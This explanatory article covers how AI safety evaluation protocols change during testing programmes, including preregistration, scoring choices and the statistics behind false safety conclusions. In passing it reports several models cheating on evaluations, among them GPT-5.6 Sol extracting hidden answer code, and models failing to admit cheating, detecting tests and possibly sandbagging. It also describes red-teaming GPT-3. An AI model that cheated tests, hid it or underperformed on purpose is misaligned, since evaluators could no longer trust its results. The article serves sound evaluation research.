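# Changing AI safety evaluation protocols during a programme: rules set in advance and prior consultation

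## What is an evaluation protocol, and why does it change during a programme?

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause serious harm. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether the model can break into a computer network or help a novice with dangerous biology. Others test for bad conduct, such as lying or doing things that nobody assigned. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, postpone it or add safeguards, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Because the methods are new and models improve within months, evaluators often have to alter a test while they are still using it, and how they alter it affects whether anyone should believe the conclusion.

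An evaluation protocol is the written procedure for a test: the tasks, the prompts, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts, the scoring, the analysis and the rule for drawing a conclusion. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, uses the term more narrowly in its 2026 guidance, *Best Practice*, to mean the operational steps from choosing test items to scoring outputs. The wider sense is more useful for judging changes because two evaluators can agree on every score and still draw different conclusions.

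### From a result to a safety conclusion

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described most of the chain in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024). The chain begins with a risk model, a specific path from something an AI model can do to harm in the world. For example, an inexperienced attacker might use a model to get into a company's network. Evaluators then choose tasks that stand in for steps on that path. For hacking, AISI often uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a target computer system.

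The next step is elicitation, which means working on prompts, tools, settings or fine-tuning (extra training) to bring out what the model can do. Without it, a low score may only reflect a poor setup, not a lack of ability. Scoring is simple when the model either finds the flag or does not. Open-ended answers need a human expert to score them, or a second AI model that applies a written marking scheme.

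Analysis turns the marks into a figure. AISI explains in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* that it mainly reports the pass rate, or pass@k, from its tests before a model's release. This is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 10%, ten attempts give about 65%, so the score means little without the number of attempts.

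The last two parts of a protocol are the threshold and the decision rule. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a stated response, such as stronger safeguards, is required. A decision rule states which results lead to which conclusion or action. In 2024, AISI aimed to attach a set of evaluations to each threshold and to define in advance which results would count as above it.

In practice, evaluators often follow protocols more loosely. The nonprofit evaluator METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that the model completes successfully half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it considered none of its time-horizon figures robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on benchmark scores that OpenAI had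 shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but it rested on judgement rather than on the measurement METR had set out to make.

### Who takes part, and what makes a programme

The developer builds the model, runs its own tests and controls everyone else's access. An outside evaluator brings independence and specialist knowledge, usually on terms the developer has agreed to. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. METR reported that the review changed none of its conclusions, but it also warned readers against treating the exercise as formal oversight. An oversight body is a regulator, government institute, board or independent reviewer entitled to examine an evaluation or its conclusion. The roles can overlap, as they do at AISI, which runs tests itself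 and also informs government. Nor is there a settled standard for what a rigorous audit of an AI company involves, as Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

A programme is a series of evaluations that evaluators run over time for one purpose, on one model or on successive models. AISI tests models before and after release, and has proposed testing again when a model gains new tools or when outsiders discover a new way to draw out its abilities. People compare a programme's results with one another, and the trend is often the main finding, so a change to the protocol halfway through affects every comparison that spans it, whereas a flaw in a single test spoils only one result. Evaluators cannot always fix this by retesting earlier models. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured,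 partly because some were no longer publicly available.

### Six kinds of change

| Kind of change | What it involves | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug | Correcting an error in the code, set-up or analysis | How something is measured |
| Improving elicitation | Giving the model better prompts, more tools, more computation or fine-tuning | How something is measured |
| Replacing tasks | Adding, removing or rewriting test items | How something is measured, and sometimes what is claimed |
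| Changing the scorer | Altering the rule, marking scheme or grader that turns an output into a mark | How something is measured, and sometimes what is claimed |
| Moving the threshold | Setting a different level at which a response is due | What is claimed |
| Changing what follows | Keeping the level but altering the response | What is claimed |

Even a bug fix can change a programme's findings. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR described correcting a mistake in its statistical model. The correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones, so it changed the apparent pace of progress as well as individual scores.

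Elicitation can matter far more. An AI agent works through a task by producing tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, and evaluators usually cap how many it may use. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI raised the cap on its hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. The best models' estimated time horizon at an 80% chance of success rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

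METR's January revision, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), is a well-documented case of replacing tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which took the suite from 170 to 228. It could compare old and new figures for the 14 models it re-estimated. This is a bridging run, which means running both versions of a test on the same models to learn how their scores relate. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time for horizons, counting models since 2023, fell from 165 days to 131. METR thought the new suite was better and accepted what it called a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". The table gives two answers for tasks because "the model can do four hours of work" is a claim about different work when the mix of tasks changes.

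The scorer can also change what an evaluation measures. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's test, for example by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's standard method counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting those attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. All three calculations used the same model outputs. The first figure measures work done as the task demands, while the second comes closer to measuring whether the model can get full marks by any route.

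An invented case illustrates the last two kinds. A developer has promised stronger safeguards before release for any model that solves at least half the tasks in a hacking suite. If the developer raises the threshold to 70%, a model that scored 60% no longer needs the safeguards, even though nobody has rerun the test. If the developer instead keeps the threshold at half but replaces the safeguards with a review after release, the model still crosses the threshold, but a reader can no longer infer that it has stronger safeguards. Such changes are especially open to dispute when a company makes them to its own policy, because it is rewriting a commitment that binds it.

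The International Network recommends version numbers in which the first figure marks a significant redesign, the second an addition or adjustment, and the third a bug fix. The scheme covers only the test and its code, so moving a threshold would not change the version number. A single update can also fall into more than one of these categories. In late 2026 AISI found that a set-up error in Zero Energy, its simulated attack on a company network, had started models further inside the network than intended. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will correct the error in the next version, strengthen the network's isolation and test two starting positions. Correcting the error is a bug fix, but the other two changes make it a different test.

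### Why evaluators change a protocol

Evaluation protocols change partly because the science is immature. In early 2026, when the US standards agency NIST sought comments on its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

Saturation is the most visible reason to change a protocol. A test is saturated when the strongest models score so highly that it no longer tells them apart. METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes its enlarged suite as "now nearly saturated". AISI took five months to build the cybersecurity test Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Saturation also makes the other choices in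 a protocol matter more. METR found that its estimates became more sensitive to analysis decisions as its suite neared saturation.

Leaked test items can also inflate scores. A model whose training data included the questions may do better on them than on new ones of equal difficulty, so evaluators keep items private or replace them. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes NIST's new testing programme, which uses blind datasets for this reason, though its first tests concern image analysis, not safety.

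Protocols also change in response to how the models under test behave. AISI reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked had attempted to cheat, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. Evaluators respond by closing loopholes, cutting off internet access and adding monitors.

Models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. OpenAI has acknowledged that an environment realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In the study OpenAI relied on, by its researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, six models heeded warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in the test than in comparable real use, so the test made them look less safe than they were. The model's guess about the test's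 aim seemed to matter most. Models succeeded in 61% of attempts when they guessed the aim correctly and in 23% when they guessed the opposite aim. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, but the result means that an evaluator who spots test recognition cannot assume it has raised the score or lowered it.

The way a model is hosted can also distort evaluation results. Hosting companies may compress a model to save computation or change its configuration, and the evaluator then measures a weakened copy. The International Network advises comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap.

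New information about threats can make a sound test irrelevant. A new software framework for agents, or a new way around safeguards, changes what an attacker could achieve with the same model. After the Zero Energy results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. An evaluation whose tasks came from such an analysis would need new tasks.

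Finally, deadlines force evaluators to make changes they would not otherwise choose. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine its Astra model but received four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, NPR reported. To deal with short deadlines, AISI planned tiers of testing, according to its 2024 account, so that a worrying result in the quick automated tests triggers slower and deeper ones.

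### The risk in changing and the risk in standing still

All of these reasons are respectable, which makes them hard to police, because an evaluator or developer who hopes for a particular result can usually find one that justifies altering the test in its favour. METR published three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11, 71 and 270 hours, each based on a different scoring rule. Anyone free to choose the rule after seeing the data could have reported only the figure they preferred.

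Keeping a protocol unchanged is no safer than changing it. Suppose AISI had kept its cap of 2.5 million tokens so that scores stayed comparable from year to year, and a threshold was set at 8 hours. The programme would have placed models at 2 hours when they could reach 14. This is a false safety conclusion, meaning a finding that a model is below a threshold when it is at or above it.

How evaluators classify a change therefore depends largely on when they make it. An amendment is a documented change to the protocol that evaluators make before they see the results it affects. A deviation is any departure from the protocol that they neither specified in advance nor made by amendment, and the term does not imply fault. The same change can be both. For example, a corrected formula is an amendment for models that evaluators have yet to test, but a deviation for results they have already seen,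 unless the protocol provided for such corrections.

Two recent AI studies, neither of them a safety evaluation, carefully recorded which changes were amendments and which were deviations. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), the researchers replaced a random comparison that would almost never have produced the pattern they needed, and froze this amendment before the runs it applied to. When one run exceeded the text-length limit, they repeated that part of the experiment with a higher limit and listed the repeat as a deviation. The other runs had stayed within the old limit, so the higher one could not have changed their results.

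While auditing their own paper, *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), the researchers found that one rule in their preregistration, the dated plan they had lodged beforehand, could be read in two ways. By then they had already seen the outputs. One claim was inconclusive under the narrower reading but failed under the general rule, which they decided should govern.

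## How can a change made after seeing results lead to a false safety conclusion?

A statistical test begins with a null hypothesis, a claim that stands unless the data count strongly against it. In most research the null hypothesis is that there is no effect: the drug does not work, or the two groups do not differ. If evaluators did the same in AI safety, they would presume a model harmless until a test showed otherwise, and a small or poorly designed test would favour release because it would seldom detect a danger. The null hypothesis should instead be that the model is at or above the threshold. Evaluators should call the model safe only when the results would be very unlikely for a model at or above that threshold, which limits the risk of a false safety conclusion.

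Some recent proposals also put the burden of proof on whoever claims that a system is safe. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) would certify a system only if an upper bound on its failure rate is within a limit set publicly in advance. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which concerns studies of how much AI helps people to do harm, argues that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so researchers who find no significant effect should have to show that any effect lies within bounds they set beforehand. It also warns that strict corrections for running many tests can hide real risks. That is true when the null hypothesis is "no danger", because strictness then makes danger harder to detect. If the null hypothesis is instead that the model is dangerous, strictness makes it harder to declare the model safe.

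### One test, five ways to score it

Suppose a developer must add safeguards to any model that can solve at least 20% of a certain class of dangerous tasks. An evaluator draws 100 of these tasks at random and will call the model safe if it solves 13 or fewer. The cut-off has to be well below 20 because of luck. A model with a true rate of 20% solves 20 tasks on average, but sometimes it solves far fewer. If the tasks are independent, its chance of solving 13 or fewer is

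Σ (from *k* = 0 to 13) C(100, *k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(100 − *k*) ≈ 0.047,

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* tasks out of 100. So a model exactly at the threshold passes about 4.7% of the time. A cut-off of 14 would raise this to 8.0%, which makes 13 the highest cut-off that keeps the error below the customary 5%. Models further above the threshold pass less often. One with a true rate of 25% would pass well under 1% of the time.

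The 4.7% holds only if the evaluator settled on one way of counting successes before seeing the results. Tasks like these usually allow several. The evaluator might or might not count a partial solution, an attempt cut short by a software crash, or a success that needed a hint. Suppose there are five defensible scoring variants with independent results, and each gives a dangerous model at the threshold a 4.7% chance of passing. If the evaluator may look at all five results before choosing a variant, the model fails only when all five scores are above 13. The chance of a false safety conclusion is therefore 1 − (1 − 0.047)^5, or about 21%. The error grows because the model has five chances to pass, even though none of the variants is worse than the original.

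Real scoring variants are not independent, because they mark the same tasks and usually the same outputs. A model that scores low by chance on one set of tasks will tend to score low on it under every variant, so a second variant adds little to the first one's chance of error. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* gives the general formula for the combined chance of error, which is one minus the probability that none of the correlated results crosses the cut-off. With a normal approximation to the 100-task example, five variants with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair give an error rate of about 16%. At a correlation of 0.8 the rate is about 11%, and if the five variants always agree it is 4.7%, the same as for a single variant.

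In *Big little lies*, Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) simulated researchers who measure several outcomes and report whichever is significant. With ten uncorrelated outcomes, about 40% of the simulated studies reported a significant effect when none existed. This false-positive rate was lower with fewer outcomes or higher correlations between them, but larger samples did not reduce it.

Shared tasks do not help, however, when the variants differ in what they count. The calculation above assumes that the model's true rate is 20% under every variant. If one variant gave no credit for partial solutions, and the same model's true rate under it were therefore 15%, that variant alone would pass the model about 35% of the time. METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol differed because of what was counted, not because of luck in the draw of tasks.

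### Looking at results as they arrive

An evaluator who sticks to one scoring rule can still give a model several chances to pass by checking the score during the run and stopping when it looks good. Medical researchers have calculated how much such repeated checks raise the risk of a false finding. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) considers trials that compare two equally effective treatments and test for a difference at regular intervals, each time at a nominal error rate of 5%. The chance of at least one false finding is 8% with two tests, 14% with five and 19% with ten, and it approaches certainty as the number of tests grows without limit.

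Five independent tests at the 5% level would give about a 23% chance of finding at least one false difference. Repeated looks raise the chance less because each one includes all the earlier data, much as scoring variants raise it less when they share tasks. Pocock's figures count false differences in either direction, but only a misleadingly low score matters in a safety test, so the inflation there is slightly smaller.

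One of Pocock's examples shows how much interim results can change. In a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, the response rates were nearly equal at the third of five planned analyses, at 18 of 40 patients and 17 of 36. By the fifth, the difference was statistically significant at the conventional 5% level. Pocock called it interesting but inconclusive, because a trial with five analyses needs a stricter significance level at each one (see the later discussion of statistical methods).

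An evaluator can reach a false safety conclusion this way without being dishonest. Pocock reports a survey of 40 cancer trials, 33 of which had analysed their results while still running. Of the 38 whose organisers described their policy on stopping early, 22 had no rule for it. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* notes that researchers often regard adding participants and testing again as a legitimate way to make a study more sensitive. Similarly, an AI evaluator might run 100 tasks, find that the model narrowly fails by solving 15, and add another 50 "to be more certain". More data usually helps, but this evaluator would have stopped at 100 if the model had solved 12. A dangerous model therefore gets a second chance if it narrowly fails, but is not retested if it passes by luck.

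### The garden of forking paths

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, extended the point to people who carry out only one analysis. They write *y* for the data and φ for the choices made in an analysis, such as what to exclude and how to code the answers. A researcher who fixes φ in advance performs the test *T*(*y*; φ). One who tries many versions and reports the best is "fishing". Gelman and Loken thought that most researchers do neither, and instead look at the data, make choices that seem sensible given what they see, and run a single test, *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)), in which the choices depend on the data. Different data would have led to different, equally sensible choices, so the test has more ways to come out positive than its stated error rate allows for.

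Choosing an analysis after seeing the results can make the reported error rate wrong, even if the researcher ran only one analysis. An error rate describes what would happen over many repetitions, so it depends on what the researcher would have done with other results. Gelman and Loken admit that it can seem unfair to criticise people for analyses they never performed, but they argue that anyone who relies on a p-value has already accepted this kind of reasoning.

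Gelman and Loken give the example of a study of whether men's arm size was related to their views on redistributing wealth. An effect in the American sample was not significant until the researchers removed two survey questions that seemed unreliable there. Gelman and Loken accept that this decision may have made perfect sense, but it still depended on the data.

Dropping a faulty question is very similar to what AI evaluators do when they clean up a task suite. Suppose the model solves 16 of the 100 tasks. The evaluator, surprised by the score, reads the 16 successful transcripts and finds that the model cheated in three. Disqualifying them lowers the score to 13, and the model passes. Each disqualification is correct, but nobody has read the 84 failures, where the model may have lost just as many points to broken tools or ambiguous instructions. If the first score had been 12, the evaluator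 would not have read any transcripts. Looking for errors only when the score is too high, and only among the successes, can lower a score but never raise it. Cheating is common enough that evaluators will often find successes that should be disqualified.

Using language models adds many more choices that can affect a result. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examines researchers who use a model to label text. They must choose the model, the prompt wording, the randomness setting and the way of turning outputs into labels, and small changes in any of these can alter the conclusion. The paper distinguishes the risk of a false conclusion, which is the chance that a randomly chosen reasonable configuration produces one, from its feasibility, which means that at least one configuration does. A fixed, impartial choice carries only the risk, whereas someone determined to get a particular answer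 needs only one configuration that produces it. For an evaluator whose choices depend on the results, the chance of a false conclusion lies somewhere between these two cases, and neither the evaluator nor the reader can tell where.

One proposed remedy is to commit to a configuration and then test it on the next eligible model to be released. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) examined this remedy using two tasks in which the effect of interest was absent by construction, so any configuration that showed it had to be wrong. It checked whether such a configuration would still produce the effect on the new model. Evaluators cannot wait for the next model when they need a safety conclusion about the current one, but the same logic favours settling prompts and scoring on earlier models.

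Choices made after seeing the results matter less when the answer is clear. Gelman and Loken say that having many possible analyses would not be a huge problem if real differences and samples were large and measurement error was small. If a model solves 1 task in 100, hardly any defensible scoring rule will raise that to 14. Near the cut-off, however, a few disputed tasks decide the outcome, and a release may depend on them. For this reason, *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that evaluators agree on capability thresholds when they design a test rather than debate them during it.

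### How much scoring matters in practice

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) shows how far such choices can move a safety result. A scaffold is software that wraps a model and organises its work, for example by giving it tools or splitting a question into parts. To find out whether scaffolds make models less safe, Gringras tested six models on four benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds. After exclusions, the main analysis covered 60,112 scored answers.

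Gringras preregistered the hypotheses, the scoring, the main statistical model and a list of 29 analytic choices that could affect the findings. He also set a margin of 2 percentage points, within which he would treat a scaffold as making no practical difference. Two of the three scaffolds fell within that margin. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into sub-questions for separate calls to the model and combines the answers. It lowered the overall rate of safe answers from 75.9% to 68.6%.

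To see whether this depended on the analysis, Gringras varied three of the choices: which benchmarks to include, which models to include, and whether to count unreadable answers as unsafe or leave them out. This gave 18 versions of the analysis. Map-reduce was significantly harmful in all 18. The effects of the other two scaffolds, both less than 1 point overall, were significant in 15 and 12. Someone who wanted to report that these two scaffolds had a significant effect, or that they had no significant effect, could have found a respectable analysis to support it. For one model, Gemini 3 Pro, a scaffold that gives the model simple tools lowered its score by 1.6 points when unreadable answers counted as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points when they were left out.

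Changing the scorer had larger effects. The preregistered plan for the refusal benchmark was to use a second AI model as the judge, but an earlier version of the paper used a simple program that looks for typical refusal phrases. Gringras compared the two scorers on five exploratory findings and found that the keyword program would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. With the AI judge, an apparent 14.2-point fall for the model DeepSeek on borderline questions became a 3.6-point rise, and the share of intermediate steps that seemed to leak information dropped from 39.3% to 4.4%. Knowing that a scorer is crude is therefore not enough to tell which way it errs.

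The preregistered plan gave Gringras a reason, independent of the findings, to prefer the AI judge, but the plan could not show that the judge was right. Another model agreed with the judge on about 95% of the answers in a validation sample, though both could have made the same mistakes.

Preregistration also did not catch bugs. In a side experiment on commercial scaffolds, a program for extracting multiple-choice answers mistook the pronoun "I" for an answer option. This produced a 48-point gap between two products, which fell to 15 points once Gringras corrected the program. Another error left the answer options out of the prompt, so no model ever chose "unknown" and the scaffolds appeared to make models much more biased. Both results had plausible explanations. Gringras found the errors only by reading the raw prompts and answers, and running the analysis in many versions had not revealed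 the first one. Some changes after seeing the results are therefore necessary, because the results expose the fault.

These benchmarks measure fairly mild forms of misconduct, not the ability to hack or build weapons, and Gringras left open whether scores on dangerous-capability tests would change as much. He had built the software largely with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models under test. When he left that model out, the harm from map-reduce remained, but the small effects of the other two scaffolds were no longer significant.

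### When the protocol should have changed

Forbidding all changes once testing starts can be worse than allowing them, as the 100-task example shows. Suppose the model would solve 20% of the tasks with good prompts and tools, but the protocol specifies a poor setup that brings out only half of this ability. Its success rate is then 10%, and its chance of solving 13 or fewer tasks is about 88%. A false safety conclusion is therefore about four times as likely as it was with a free choice among five independent variants, even though nobody has chosen among scoring rules or looked at the data early.

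Adding more tasks would not help. With 1,000 tasks and a cut-off recalculated to keep the nominal error at 5%, the model would pass almost every time. The error rate accounts for chance in which tasks are drawn, but the fault here is in the test setup. AISI's original token cap weakened its hacking tests in this way.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) trace this mistake to the assumption that the evaluators' elicitation was good enough. They think evaluators may be able to justify this assumption for misuse by outsiders if the evaluators have more access than an attacker would, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to fine-tune it. For harm that a model might do on its own initiative, evaluators would need to elicit close to its full abilities. A model might also underperform on purpose, and Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify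 the assumption in that case.

A protocol can also be too weak because it uses too few prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a "clean sheet", a test with no harmful outputs, provides. AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful prompts, has 520 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 has about a 59% chance of a clean sheet on a set of that size. Kaur calculates that the clean sheet multiplies the odds that the model has this harm rate, rather than one half as high, by 0.77, so the evaluator learns very little. If the harm is rare, keeping such a test unchanged for consistency means repeating a test that a dangerous model will usually pass.

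Suppose an evaluator finds, after the model has scored 9, that a tool was broken throughout the run. The evaluator then knows that the score does not measure the model's ability. Strictly following the closed protocol would still mean reporting the 9, and calling the model safe on that basis could be a false conclusion.

### Should changes that raise measured danger get less scrutiny?

If calling a dangerous model safe is the more harmful error, there is an obvious case for a stricter standard for changes that make a model look safer. Evaluators would need strong justification for those changes, but they could freely make changes that can only make the model look more dangerous.

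The argument is sound for one model and one fixed threshold. If the evaluator may only raise scores, any result that passes after the change would also have passed before it. A model at the threshold therefore passes at most 4.7% of the time, even if the evaluator chooses the change after seeing the data and for bad reasons.

It is hard to tell which protocol changes cannot lower a model's measured risk. Counting extra attempts alongside the old ones cannot lower it, because a task already solved stays solved. Neither can treating every disputed output as a success. Most improvements to a protocol, however, could move the score either way. A new prompt can lead the model to refuse, and new tasks may be harder than the old ones. METR's revised task suite raised some models' time horizons and lowered others'. In Gringras's experiment, map-reduce raised Claude Opus 4.6's sycophancy by 16.8 points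 and lowered Llama 4's by 18.8 points on the same questions. Evaluators can avoid this problem by keeping the old result and basing the decision on the higher of the two scores. The change then cannot lower the score they use, so they don't have to predict its direction.

That rule increases false alarms. The following table uses the five independent scoring variants from earlier to compare a model at the threshold with a much weaker one whose true rate is 10%.

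| Which score decides | Model at 20%: wrongly passes | Model at 10%: wrongly fails |
|---|---|---|
| One score, fixed in advance | 4.7% | 12% |
| The lowest of five | 21% | under 0.01% |
| The highest of five | under 0.01% | 48% |

Under the strictest rule, nearly half of the models well below the threshold would fail. Variants that share tasks would lower this figure, as they do for the other error. Developers would still sometimes delay models or add safeguards unnecessarily, and if alarms became common, people might stop taking them seriously.

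A change that raises scores improves a test only if it widens the gap between safe and dangerous models. Kaur points out that a method which draws harmful outputs from 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones provides no evidence about whether a model is safe, since each result is equally likely for both kinds. If the method instead succeeds with only 10% of safe models, a single failure to draw out harm is strong evidence of safety. Better elicitation often widens the gap because it draws out an ability that only the dangerous model has, whereas marking every ambiguous answer as harmful may just raise all the scores together.

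When a safety claim is a comparison, even a change that raises measured danger can make the conclusion falsely reassuring. Suppose a developer says that new training has halved a model's success rate on dangerous tasks, from 20% to 10%. If the evaluator then improves elicitation only for the old version, that version's score rises and the training looks more effective than it was. Similarly, if evaluators strengthen the test only for this year's models, part of the apparent growth in danger since earlier years comes from the test. To separate that part from real growth, they need a bridging run, in which they apply both versions of the test to the same model.

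There is therefore little reason to make a more demanding test wait for approval, but only when the evaluator compares one model with a fixed threshold, keeps the original score and lets the higher score decide. The evaluator still needs to record the change, because they may later want to reverse it. For instance, a stricter scoring rule may turn out to flag harmless answers. Going back to the old rule would then lower the measured danger, so it would need the same justification as any other change that does so.

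## What should be fixed before testing starts, and what can be left open?

Evaluators can prevent the errors described above by writing down the whole protocol before testing, because choices made before the results exist cannot depend on them. For a new AI model this is only partly possible, because evaluators do not know which prompts and tools will bring out its abilities until they have tried some. They therefore have to work out which choices require trying the model first, and stop those choices from distorting the conclusion.

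### What AISI settles before it receives a model

In its 2024 account, AISI describes finishing the design of an evaluation before it starts connecting the model to its testing systems. Staff write, review and approve the experiments, and approve a draft of the report before there are any results. Research directors and outside advisers comment at this stage, when their criticism can still change the test.

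Drafting the report early exposes gaps in the plan. Someone who writes "the model solved __ of the 100 tasks and is therefore below the threshold" has to know which tasks count, how many attempts the model gets and how many solved tasks would reach the threshold.

AISI's preregistration covers the background and risk models, the tasks, the baselines (scores of humans or other models for comparison), the scoring, the analysis and the headline claims readers should expect. For elicitation, AISI registers the procedure but leaves out the final prompts, the tool setup and settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's outputs are.

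Evaluators can decide how to mark answers and what level of ability would be dangerous before testing starts, because they can develop the marking scheme on older models and the dangerous level does not depend on which model they test next. But AISI tunes its prompts by experiment once it has access to the model, so the final versions do not exist when it approves the plan. Reusing the last model's prompts could make the test too weak, like the poor setup in the earlier 100-task example.

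Registering the elicitation procedure still matters, because an evaluator who can choose any prompts could otherwise stop trying early. A plan might commit the team to 40 hours of work, at least five prompt designs and two sets of tools, and require it to use whichever setup scores highest in practice. The team can then adapt to the model, but can't stop early because of a reassuringly low score.

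AISI says it works this way mainly for practical reasons, to save time during testing and leave room for quality checks. Its account does not mention publishing a dated copy of the plan or depositing one with a third party. Outsiders would need such a copy to check that AISI had kept to its plan, so the practice it describes is closer to pre-specification than to strict preregistration.

### Separate tasks for exploring, tuning and testing

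Evaluators can leave prompts open safely if they never tune them on the tasks that decide the result. AISI keeps the tasks it uses for elicitation apart from those it uses for testing. A fuller version divides the tasks into three sets:

- **Exploratory tasks**, on which evaluators read the model's outputs, repair bugs and learn how it behaves.
- **Tuning tasks**, on which they compare candidate setups and choose the best.
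- **Evaluation tasks**, which they run once, with the chosen setup.

The exploratory and tuning sets need to be separate because people who have studied a task tend to write prompts that suit it. Comparing prompts on the same tasks would favour those that happened to contain the best hints.

In the 100-task example, a model with a true success rate of 10% wrongly fails about 12% of the time. If the evaluator tries ten equally good prompts on the evaluation tasks and keeps the highest score, that rate would rise to 1 − 0.876^10, or about 73%, if the prompts' results were independent. It would be lower than that because the prompts share the same tasks. If the evaluator instead picks a prompt using separate tuning tasks and runs it once on the evaluation tasks, the rate returns to about 12%.

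Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) show in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* how misleading a single set of tasks can be. They tested whether they could safely cut a model's computation short once the model had repeated the same answer several times. They tried 3,520 versions of this stopping rule against three pass marks, fixed in advance, for saving computation without losing accuracy. They split the problems 60/20/20. On the largest set, 478 rules reached at least one pass mark, but none did on the second set, which they used for selection. With only the largest set, they could have reported that a rule worked. A different method met all three pass marks, so the marks were achievable.

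Splitting the tasks into tuning and evaluation sets does not protect against weak elicitation, because a poor prompt will usually do as badly on one set as on the other. The split also fails if tasks in one set are near-copies of tasks in the other, so two hacking tasks built around the same software flaw, for example, belong in the same set. Over a long programme, evaluation tasks become tuning tasks if evaluators study this year's failures on them to improve next year's prompts.

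With a split, the evaluator can fix the protocol in two steps, and should keep a dated record of each.

| Choice | When to fix it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and decision rule | Before access to the model | What counts as dangerous does not depend on this model's score |
| Scoring, including crashes, cheating and partial solutions | Before access | Evaluators can test the rules on older models |
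| Evaluation tasks and number of attempts | Before access | Either could be chosen to suit the result |
| Elicitation methods, minimum effort and rule for picking a setup | Before access | Otherwise a weak effort can pass as a complete one |
| Final prompts, tools and settings | After tuning, before the evaluation tasks are run | They depend on how the model responds |
| Extra analyses | At any time, if labelled exploratory | They do not decide the conclusion |

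### PREP-Eval, from first goals to final report

AISI lists what its registration contains but gives little guidance on writing one. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) sets out a six-phase procedure adapted from a long-established guide to data-mining projects. One of its worked cases applies the procedure in retrospect to an exercise that Casper and colleagues published in 2023. Casper's team red-teamed a version of GPT-3, attacking it to find its faults, and looked for prompts that would make it state falsehoods.

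In Phase 1, the evaluator sets the goals by describing the purpose (1.1), turning it into measurable objectives (1.2) and assessing resources, constraints and risks (1.3). In the GPT-3 case, the objective was to raise the share of false statements from about 30% to above 70%, using reasonably varied prompts. The main resource was a budget for labelling 20,000 sentences as true, false or neither, and one risk was that the labels would be too poor to train a classifier.

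In Phase 2, the design phase, the evaluator surveys the available methods (2.1), chooses among them and justifies the choice (2.2), and specifies the analysis (2.3). Carro and colleagues do not accept a benchmark's popularity as a justification. The GPT-3 analysis would compare 100 prompts from an automatic generator with 100 ordinary ones.

In phase 3, the evaluator drafts a project plan and circulates it for comment (3.1), then registers all the work so far in a time-stamped repository (3.2). The registration can be private or public, and the evaluator may first remove sensitive details. Casper's team had not registered a plan.

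The evaluator then collects the data in phase 4, starting with pilot runs, and analyses it in phase 5. In the GPT-3 case, 74% of the completions from generated prompts were false, against 30% for the ordinary ones. When the team used ChatGPT instead of people to label the training sentences, the reported share rose from 17% to 76%, but the completions were mostly toxic text or nonsense and showed no real tendency to be untrue. Both reported figures exceeded the 70% target, so a plan that did not specify who would label the sentences could have counted either version as a success.

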